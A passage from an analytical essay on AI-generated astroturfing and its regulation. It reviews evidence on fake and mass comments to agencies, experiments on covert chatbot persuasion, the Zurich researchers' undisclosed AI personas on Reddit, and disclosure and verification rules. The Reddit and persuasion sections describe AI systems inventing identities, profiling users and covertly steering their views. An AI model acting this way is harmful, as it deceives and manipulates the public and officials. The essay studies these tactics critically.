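GPT-3 made some obvious mistakes. One email began "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father", which made at least one legislator suspicious. Newer models seldom make such mistakes, but legislators now know that AI can write letters, so the gap in reply rates could have grown or shrunk since 2020.

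### Changes to federal rules

Federal rulemaking allows a better test, because researchers can compare what commenters asked for with what the agency did. Steven Balla and colleagues made this comparison for about a thousand mass comment campaigns aimed at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). One of the researchers summarised an early version of the study, covering 21 rules, for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center.

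The EPA acknowledged 81 per cent of the campaigns and 79 per cent of the comments that companies and organisations wrote themselves. But on average it referred to each organisation's comment 14 times and to each campaign only three times. The final rules matched the changes that organisations requested 42 per cent of the time and those that campaigns requested 26 per cent of the time. The campaigns' letters averaged 223 words and mostly expressed support or opposition, while the organisations often supplied data and legal arguments.

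Environmental groups ran about 60 per cent of these campaigns, and many of the letters presumably came from real supporters. If letters from thousands of real people seldom get a rule changed, there is little reason to expect fabricated letters to do better.

Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* argues that Balla and colleagues made the wrong comparison. The Sierra Club, for example, may send a long legal comment and also organise form letters to strengthen its lawyers' case. Using a random sample of rules, Judge-Lord instead tested whether a coalition wins more often when it adds a mass campaign, and found little evidence that it does.

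There was some evidence of an indirect effect. Members of Congress were more likely to intervene when groups had mobilised the public, and coalitions with more members of Congress on their side won more often. But those members disproportionately sided with business, while public interest groups ran most of the campaigns. Groups may also decide when to campaign based on their chances of winning, which makes the campaign's effect hard to isolate.

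Campaigns can also make a decision easier to defend without changing it. The broadband industry wanted its 2017 comments to give the FCC's chairman "cover" for a repeal he already favoured. Comparing the proposed and final rules would not reveal that effect.

Specific arguments influence agencies more than large numbers of comments do. *DOCKET*, the collection of 42.3 million comments, links what commenters said to individual provisions of the rules. When an agency modified a provision, it adopted wording directly from 10.8 per cent of the comments on that provision and responded in its own words to the substance of another 11.8 per cent. For provisions the agency added, the figures were 26 and 32 per cent.

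These figures cover only comments that software had matched to a modified or added provision, so they do not mean that a quarter of all comments change a rule. Agencies modified 8 per cent of the proposed provisions that the researchers tracked, and only about 18 per cent of all comments could be linked to any agency response. A language model also judged whether the agency had borrowed the wording, and human reviewers agreed with it in 80 per cent of the cases they checked. Allowing for the disagreements, the rates would be closer to 9 and 21 per cent. Even when the wording matches, the agency might have got it from a meeting or another commenter.

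The researchers also grouped near-identical comments before analysing them, so a million copies of a form letter counted roughly as one comment. The uptake rates are therefore not evidence that sending more copies increases a comment's influence.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, found more direct evidence against the idea that agencies decide by counting comments. They examined 12,243 requirements in proposed EPA rules. The EPA revised 69 per cent of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5 per cent of the others. But when Fan and Yao compared requirements within the same rule, the difference could have been due to chance. The overall gap may exist because controversial rules attract both more comments and more revision.

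The EPA revised requirements about as often when someone had supported them (68 per cent) as when someone had opposed them (62 per cent), and most of its revisions were to requirements no one had commented on. Fan and Yao also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which agencies made no corresponding change to the text about two-thirds of the time they cited a comment.

*When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised. The agencies agreed to clarify the language more than half the time, but were less willing to change the policy.

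These results suggest that comments from a few invented nurses would mislead a federal agency more than a million form letters would. A false name adds less to a legal argument, because staff can check the argument no matter who sends it.

### Why a local board may care more about volume

A federal agency has to justify its rules with reasons that will survive a court challenge. *Policy Influence* quotes the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's answer to several pressure campaigns. The bureau said that counting comments might give some insight into public interest, but that it "must base its determinations in rulemaking on the facts and the law".

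Elected members of a local board also have to think about the next election. A member can often vote against a proposal because residents seem to dislike it, without refuting the staff's evidence. Pollsters rarely ask a county's residents about a pipeline or a water heater rule, so emails may be the best evidence of local opinion that members have. A few hundred emails also stand out when most agenda items attract almost none.

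This is a plausible theory, but the known cases don't settle it. People inside the South Coast air district thought the emails had influenced its vote, while Knox County cancelled its camera contract despite the letter-writing campaign. State legislators in Cluverius's survey were unmoved by volume or even put off by it, which also suggests that not all elected officials count emails. They would learn little by counting, because even if all 20,000 South Coast emails were genuine, they would have come from about one in 850 of the region's residents.

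### Changing the public's mind

Many experiments have found that AI chatbots can change people's political views. Nearly all of them paid people to discuss a chosen subject with a chatbot set up to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

Researchers built a chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters from three states used normally for four weeks before being randomly divided into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

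| Average shift towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations (a measure of how widely views vary) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| In a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change in the vote could easily be chance, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

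Hidden persuasion did badly partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. The brief mentions also had little effect. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who received the argument, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

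People also noticed. Those in the hidden-persuasion group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The experiment is more like a company steering its own users than an astroturf campaign, which usually has to reach people through posts or messages. The participants also knew they were in a study, and a less cautious chatbot might have persuaded more of them. But astroturfers also have difficulty getting people's attention. If a campaign could give one voter in a hundred the full open conversation, it would move the overall vote by only about 0.2 points.

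AI may be more useful for getting people to act on views they already hold. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 14,779 British adults. An AI model tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral subject.

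The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while attitudes changed mainly among those who did not. Giving people facts about the issue changed their attitudes the most, but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. A study that measures only opinions could therefore miss much of what a lobbyist would want from AI.

For an advocacy firm, this is arguably a better use of AI than inventing supporters, because the people are real and agree to sign. The obstacle is finding people who will talk to the AI. With a 19.7-point increase in signing, a campaign needs about five conversations for each extra signature, or roughly 100,000 for 20,000 extra signatures. The conversations averaged seven minutes, and the researchers paid people to take part. If enough people would talk unpaid, AI could replace the telephone staff who make it expensive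 to get real consent. If the firm disclosed the sponsor, this would be ordinary grassroots lobbying.

Telling people that AI wrote a message may not weaken it much. In an experiment reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read an AI-written message about one of four policies, including drug imports and pay for college athletes. The researchers told some readers that an AI had written the message and others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The AI label did not make the message less persuasive.

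All these studies measure whether people change their own views or actions. Astroturfing can also work by making an opinion look more common than it is. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites two experiments on this kind of deception. According to their titles, astroturfed comments biased people's perceptions of public opinion and had persuasive effects.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The experiment should not have taken place, but it is the closest thing to a test of hidden AI personas on real people. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments, from 33 accounts, that moderators later released.

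For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model picked the one to publish. In one version of the experiment, a model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The accounts hid who ran them and invented identities, but they argued against whatever opinion a user had posted rather than for a sponsor's cause.

Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. According to The Decoder, the accounts received 137 deltas, and the researchers' draft reported success rates three to six times the human baseline of about 3 per cent. The accounts that used personal information had the highest success rate, at 18 per cent.

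If the accounts received 137 deltas for 1,532 comments, their overall success rate was about 9 per cent, at the bottom of the reported range, so the draft presumably left out some comments when calculating its rates. The forum's users had asked to hear opposing arguments, unlike most people who come across a political post. A delta doesn't show whether the change of mind lasted, and some of the users could have been bots.

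Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments and found that 43 per cent claimed an identity for the account, such as a profession or a personal experience. About 46 per cent referred to the other user's identity, and 67 per cent did at least one of these. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* mentions personas including a trauma victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed describe the comments as built for "persuasive efficiency", but they did not test whether these tactics earned more deltas.

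No one on the forum had agreed to take part in the experiment. 404 Media reported that the university's ethics committee had warned it would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but the committee's decisions were not binding. Reddit banned the accounts, the lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. Other researchers can't ethically repeat the experiment to check its results.

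### Why the campaigns we know about may look weaker than the rest

Most exposed AI campaigns, including the Chinese operations that OpenAI found, had hardly any audience. Investigators did not find these campaigns through random sampling, however, so they may not be representative of campaigns that remain undetected.

Campaigns with an audience are probably underrepresented among those exposed, because careless operators are easier to catch and some AI companies ban accounts before a campaign has had time to build an audience. Suppose that 80 of 100 campaigns are clumsy and have no audience, and the other 20 are skilful and have one. If investigators catch half of the clumsy campaigns and a tenth of the skilful ones, they will expose 42. Only two of those, or about 5 per cent, will have an audience, compared with 20 per cent of all 100 campaigns.

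The Reddit experiment gives some reason to worry about campaigns that investigators miss. In a passage quoted by Search Engine Journal, the researchers said users had never raised the possibility that AI wrote the comments. Moderators learned about the experiment from the researchers.

The bias can also work the other way. A journalist, or someone whose name a post misuses, is more likely to notice the post if it reaches millions, so a very successful campaign may be harder to hide than a small one. Low engagement on social media is also weak evidence about the effect of private emails to officials, which may need only a few readers. Nobody knows the net effect of these biases.

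### Trust in public input

In their Brookings article, Kreps and Kriner predict that officials will have to rely less on the volume of letters and more on polls and town meetings. If they are right, people who write genuine letters will lose influence too. Suppose an office receives 200 genuine emails but can't tell whether they are real. If staff assume that 10 per cent are fake, they may treat the emails as the views of 180 people. If they assume 60 per cent, that number falls to 80. A company with a lobbyist can still ask for a meeting, but a resident who can't attend a hearing may have no way to be heard except by writing.

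There is little direct evidence that officials already do this. In *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) ask how awareness of AI-written messages affects political participation and representation, but the project description gives no answer. The closest measured example is the university admissions officers who gave lower marks to essays they suspected AI had written. In Forsyth County, the suspicious emails seem to have made the pipeline company less credible, but when commissioners had doubts, they wrote back to constituents rather than ignoring them.

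The effect on the public is also uncertain. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people will trust platforms and other users less when they realise how much online speech may come from AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) cites research in which people largely saw AI in campaign outreach as breaking a norm, and were less willing to join a public discussion if AI ran it. But AI labels did not make policy messages less persuasive, so people who disapprove of AI outreach may still be persuaded by it.

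*Public Segmentation and the Impact of AI Use in E‐Rulemaking* (Andreu Perez, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 149 and 250 people, on reactions to federal comment dockets full of spam and to agencies that used AI to process the comments. People's attitudes depended heavily on how involved they were with the issue, but not on whether the agency used AI. The samples were small, so the experiments could have missed a modest loss of trust.

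Real groups that use a shared text can also draw suspicion. The Center for Progressive Reform, which generally favours stronger regulation, argues that officials should not dismiss a comment just because a group suggested its wording, since companies pay professionals to draft theirs.

The known cases don't show false accusations of astroturfing frightening such groups into silence. The Utah nonprofit that Kevin O'Leary accused of working for China publicly denied it. But a few neighbours without staff or access to reporters might well give up after a similar accusation, and researchers would probably never hear about it.

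## Disclosure law, identity checks and their limits

The United States and the European Union both have rules that can expose parts of an astroturf campaign. A rule might reveal the sponsor, the sender or the use of software, but hardly any rule reveals more than one of these. Clear disclosure rules would help honest advocacy groups as well as officials, because a group that has publicly reported its funding can answer anyone who calls it fake.

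### Who paid

The main federal lobbying law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, requires paid lobbyists to register and report their clients. It covers direct contact with members of Congress, their staff and senior executive officials. A firm that gets thousands of other people to contact those officials usually doesn't have to register, because it doesn't contact them itself. The Act also exempts comments filed in a public rulemaking. A company can therefore spend millions of dollars on letters and docket comments without having to report the spending as lobbying.

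In 2007 the Senate voted 55 to 43 to remove a bill's requirement that large grassroots lobbying firms register. Advocacy groups on the left and right had objected that the requirement would burden ordinary activism.

Congress has been stricter about foreign sponsors. Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, people in the United States who try to influence the American public for a foreign government must register and label their material. The Act is of little use against someone posting from China, but it is a precedent for disclosure rules that cover appeals to the public.

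Some states already apply such rules to domestic sponsors. In Washington State, anyone who spends more than a small amount on a public campaign to influence state legislation must register and report their main contributors. New York's lobbying law also covers appeals to the public about bills and regulations. California requires organisations that lobby the state to report what they spend on urging others to write. But its rules cover the legislature and state agencies, so they probably don't apply to a regional body like the South Coast air district.

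Election law requires groups to disclose more about their donors, but only when the money is spent on elections. Super PACs must name everyone who gives them more than $200. If the donor is a nonprofit, the super PAC has to name the nonprofit but not the people who fund it. A 501(c)(4) group such as Build American AI publishes an annual tax return showing its total income and its best-paid contractors, but normally names only donors who gave money for election spending. Videos about AI policy normally don't count as election spending, which is why Build American AI could offer money to influencers without revealing where the money came from.

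The European Union's regulation on political advertising has a much wider scope. Since 10 October 2025 it has covered paid messages, including posts by paid influencers, designed to influence an election, a referendum, or a legislative or regulatory process at any level of government. Each advertisement must name its sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, and give readers access to a notice showing how much the sponsor spent. The regulation doesn't cover unpaid personal opinions, and a forged letter from a resident appears to be one. In response to the regulation, Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU, so campaigners lost one of the more open ways to reach people.

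### Whose name is on it

Under federal law, knowingly making a material false statement to a government agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. For Congress, the statute covers only administrative matters and investigations, so it probably doesn't apply to forged letters about how to vote on a bill, like those Bonner's firm sent in 2009.

State impersonation laws fill some of this gap. In California it is a misdemeanour to impersonate a real person online without consent in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. A prosecutor must prove that purpose, and the law does not cover invented people.

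The largest known penalties for false comments came from New York's settlements over the FCC docket. The lead generators Fluent, React2Media and Opt-Intelligence agreed in 2021 to pay more than $4.4 million between them, and three other firms agreed in 2023 to pay $615,000. The broadband companies that funded the campaign paid no penalty. The settlements total about $5 million, while the broadband industry's budget for the whole campaign was $4.2 million. Even if the firms received only half of that budget, they could expect to profit from faking consent unless they put the chance of a penalty that size at 42 per cent or more.

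Many regulators don't pursue such cases. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy*, from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that Ohio regulators have done little about apparently fake comments attacking clean energy.

### California's SB 1159

California's new law, SB 1159, is aimed more directly at AI. Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced it in February 2026, and nobody voted against it in any of the roll calls listed in LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September. It has no urgency clause, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), makes three main changes:

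- AI systems do not count as a "person" or "member of the public" under seven state laws on matters such as public records, open meetings and rulemaking.
- Nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a human being contacted or appeared before a government agency.
- People may still use AI in their own dealings with government, provided they do so about as often as an ordinary person would.

The change to the definition may achieve very little. No agency currently treats AI as a person, so it was "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). The committee's proposed ban on fake participants is more useful because it covers invented people as well as real ones. But the section containing the ban sets no penalty and applies only to campaigns that use AI, so it doesn't cover someone who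 types 500 false letters by hand.

The law also lets agencies check for AI with tools that another state law requires large AI companies to provide. According to the committee, these tools recognise images, audio and video made by each company's own systems. They might expose a fake speaker on a video call, but they probably wouldn't help with an emailed letter.

Supporters of the bill overstated the evidence from Southern California. Cabaldon told the committee that AI had generated at least 20,000 comments there. A coalition of local governments wrote that "many" of the supposed senders had denied knowing about the comments, but only three had. A ban on faking participants is still reasonable, but this one would not apply to the South Coast emails if CiviClick is right that it used no AI.

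An early version would also have changed the definition of a person in California's campaign finance and lobbying law, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026). The final law does not amend that act. Neither change would have required a campaign to disclose who was paying for it.

### Advice to federal agencies

In 2021, ACUS issued non-binding advice that treats mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments as separate problems. For mass comments, it recommends software that groups duplicates. ACUS also recommends that agencies "welcome" a single comment with many signatures in place of thousands of copies, according to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*. A joint comment makes the organiser obvious, and little information is lost because the copies repeat the same text.

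The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) explains that ACUS's advice on computer-generated comments includes using reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from software. ACUS also suggests labelling the computer-generated comments that an agency identifies, or storing them separately. People whose names appear on comments they did not send should be able to report this, even after the deadline, and have their names removed, though this helps only those who find out. Free Press welcomed the draft's attempt to separate real comments from fake ones but worried that it still treated mass comments as a disruption.

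Regulations.gov already uses reCAPTCHA. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, commenters can remain anonymous and receive a confirmation email only if they tick a box requesting it. The email is a receipt and does not verify the name on the comment.

### Changes at Regulations.gov

The General Services Administration, which runs Regulations.gov, used to let advocacy groups collect comments on their own websites and submit them through a software connection. When the agency relaunched the site in 2021, an official told ExecutiveGov that the connection and reCAPTCHA would reduce fraud and make it clearer which organisations were submitting comments in bulk.

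GSA switched off the connection on 8 August 2025, as recorded in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025). Since then, supporters using one company's advocacy software have had to copy a prepared text, follow a link to Regulations.gov, and paste and submit the text themselves, according to Frontanes (2026) in *EveryAction*.

The change makes it harder for a contractor to send comments in the names of people who have never seen them. But someone willing to lie can still paste in other people's names, and an AI agent that can operate a web browser might do it for them. Officials have probably also lost an easy way to tell which group's software submitted a comment. Skerry argues in *No Comment* that the change favours corporate lobbyists, who already know how to use the site. Skerry's organisation, Public Citizen, itself used the connection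 and joined more than 120 groups in asking GSA to restore it.

In September 2026, GSA closed the loophole in its comment counter and clarified that the count includes unpublished comments, but it did not correct the old totals. Marcum and Haddad found that a maintenance order for a single Airbus model still showed 656,575 comments received and four posted. They could not prove that anyone had inflated the number, but could think of no other explanation.

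A bill in Congress would add more checks. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026) would require agencies to verify, as far as possible, that a human submitted each electronic comment, to label mass comments, and to publish a policy on computer-generated comments. The bill advanced on 22 July, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026). Legis1 reports that the vote was 24 to 19, with only Republicans in favour and only Democrats against.

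The bill would not require anyone to check whether the human submitting a comment was the person named on it, so a worker pasting in a thousand stolen names would pass verification. The bill's definition of mass comments covers those that are identical or "substantively identical", which leaves open whether letters reworded by a language model would count.

The original version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) would also have let agencies publish one sample of a mass comment with the number received, but the revised version dropped this. Publishing only a sample would save space but could hide the other senders' names from reporters and researchers who might contact them. The Environmental Protection Agency already posts samples for some campaigns.

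Planning Magazine reports that the South Coast district is considering its own human verification system for all comments. That system would face the same problem, because the unresolved question in 2025 was whether the named residents had agreed to the emails.

### Rules about bots and AI

California's bot disclosure law, which took effect in July 2019, prohibits using a bot to deceive people online about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, automated. It therefore does not cover campaigns about bills and regulations, however automated they are, and it may not cover an operator who has people approve the posts, even during an election.

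The EU's AI Act applies to more situations. Three of its transparency duties matter here:

- Companies that supply AI systems for talking to people must design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
- Companies that supply generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect.
- Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

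The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generative systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks. The proposal did not delay the other two duties.

Even a perfect mark would show only that a machine wrote the text. The duty to disclose AI-written text probably doesn't cover a letter emailed privately to an official, because such a letter isn't published to inform the public. The exception for editorial review is also broad, because the Act doesn't specify how long a review should take.

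### The case against stricter rules

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio. Some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and Ohio fined her $100 for leaving off her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on anonymous campaign literature by seven votes to two. The signature made one woman with a few helpers sound like a group of parents, which is a little like what astroturfers do, so a rule strict enough to stop every campaign with a misleading name would also have stopped hers.

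People can have good reasons to stay anonymous. An employee may want to report that their company breaks a safety rule, or someone without legal immigration status may want to comment on an immigration policy. An agency can promise not to publish their names, but that does little to reassure people who fear the government itself. The campaign group Oakland Privacy, which opposed SB 1159, pointed out that California's open meeting law for local bodies lets people comment under an alias. The First Amendment Coalition, another opponent, feared that an agency could declare someone an AI and then ignore their comment or records request.

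Identity checks can also discourage genuine commenters. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, which wants an investigation into the California emails, told Planning Magazine that more guardrails would have "a discouraging effect" on participation. An extra login step may lead a parent commenting late at night to give up, but it will rarely stop someone with a paid lobbyist.

AI can narrow this gap. In Britain, two Kent residents who had spent hundreds of hours fighting a planning application built Objector, a service that finds grounds for objection and writes the letters. A developer can pay a planning consultant to do similar work. The service could flood councils with weak objections, as critics warn, but a ban would also take it away from people with good objections.

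Keeping only expert comments would also be a mistake. The Center for Progressive Reform points out that federal law lets people submit "views" as well as data, so an agency shouldn't dismiss a comment just because it expresses a preference.

### What a narrower system could look like

These are strong arguments against making every commenter prove who they are, but weaker arguments against making paid organisers identify themselves. The Supreme Court has often upheld disclosure requirements for people who spend money on politics. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), it upheld a lobbying disclosure law and described one of the law's targets as pressure through "an artificially stimulated letter campaign". In 2010 it upheld disclosure rules for election advertising and, in another case, ruled that making petition signatures public is generally constitutional.

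The Supreme Court is less tolerant of broad disclosure rules. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down California's requirement that charities give the state the names of their major donors, partly because the state made little use of them. Courts would probably strike down a law that made every advocacy group list its members. A law that covered only firms paid to collect messages to officials would be more likely to survive, although the courts have not settled how far it could go.

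A disclosure rule could require such a firm to name its client and the original source of the money, report its fee, and keep a record of the text each person approved. The rule would not apply to McIntyre, a resident using a chatbot, or a union emailing its own members. The main difficulty is that a sponsor could pass money through several nonprofits, so naming only the immediate client would often reveal little.

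Agencies could combine this with lighter checks on senders:

| Check | What it can show | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA | A person probably submitted the form | Hired staff, and perhaps capable AI agents |
| Postcode question | The sender claims to live in the area | Anyone with a mailing list |
| Required confirmation email | Someone who controls the address approved the comment | Addresses that the campaign controls |
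| Login with proof of identity | The sender is probably the person named | Stolen accounts; it also deters people who need anonymity |
| Contacting a random sample | Roughly how many people deny sending their comments | A few important forgeries in a large docket |

The confirmation email would have to include the full comment and a button for "I did not send this". Agencies should use the response to label a comment, not to decide whether to accept it. Suppose 15,000 of 20,000 comments are genuine, 60 per cent of the genuine senders click to confirm, and none of the fakes do. The agency then has 9,000 confirmed comments and 11,000 unconfirmed ones. Deleting the unconfirmed comments would remove 6,000 genuine ones along with the 5,000 fakes, which would do more harm than the fakes themselves.

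Agencies can keep an anonymous option, because a good legal argument is just as good without a name. An agency could reserve closer checks for comments whose weight depends on who sent them, such as those from people who say they live in a board member's district, and contact a random sample of the other commenters. Sampling puts little burden on the public, because most commenters would never hear from the agency.

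### The rules applied to three cases

The table shows what each rule would probably have revealed about the FCC comments, the South Coast emails and the Acutus news site if the rule had been in force at the right time and place. Except where stated, the rules are otherwise unchanged in what they cover.

| Rule | FCC, 2017 | South Coast, 2025 | Acutus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying law | Nothing about the campaign | Nothing | Nothing |
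| State grassroots lobbying disclosure, extended to all public bodies | The industry group and its spending | Probably who hired Klink | Possibly who paid for articles about bills |
| Super PAC and 501(c)(4) reports | Very little | Nothing | Perhaps a payment to the vendor, but not its use of the site |
| EU political advertising rules | The sponsor of any real appeals to the public | The sponsor of the messages to residents | The sponsor of any paid article about a bill |
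| Impersonation and false statement laws | Misused names, after an investigation | The same, if the denials are true | Nothing; the reporter was invented |
| SB 1159 | Nothing; the campaign did not use AI | Nothing, unless the campaign used AI | Nothing; the site did not pose as a citizen writing to government |
| Mass comment labels in H.R. 9643 | Many comments shared a template | The same, if the wording was similar enough | Nothing |
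| Confirmation emails and random sampling | Most of the industry's supposed supporters had not agreed | Roughly how many residents had sent their emails | Nothing |
| California's bot law | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing; the site was not selling a product or seeking votes |
| EU AI Act | Nothing | Probably nothing | The "reporter" was software, if an agent wrote the emails; possibly also that AI wrote the articles |

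Confirmation emails would have worked well on the industry's FCC comments, because many carried real people's email addresses. They would have been less reliable against the student, who could have used addresses he controlled. In the South Coast case, they would have provided the evidence that five replies could not provide.

The AI Act is the only rule in the table that would have dealt directly with Acutus's invented reporter. The site's operators might have avoided labelling the articles by arguing that someone reviewed each one. But they would also have needed someone to take editorial responsibility, and the site had no named editor.

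Requiring paid organisers to name their clients would have helped in all three cases if the organisers had told the truth. But the lead generators in the FCC case lied even to their own client about consent, so a regulator would still need to call a sample of the people on an organiser's list.
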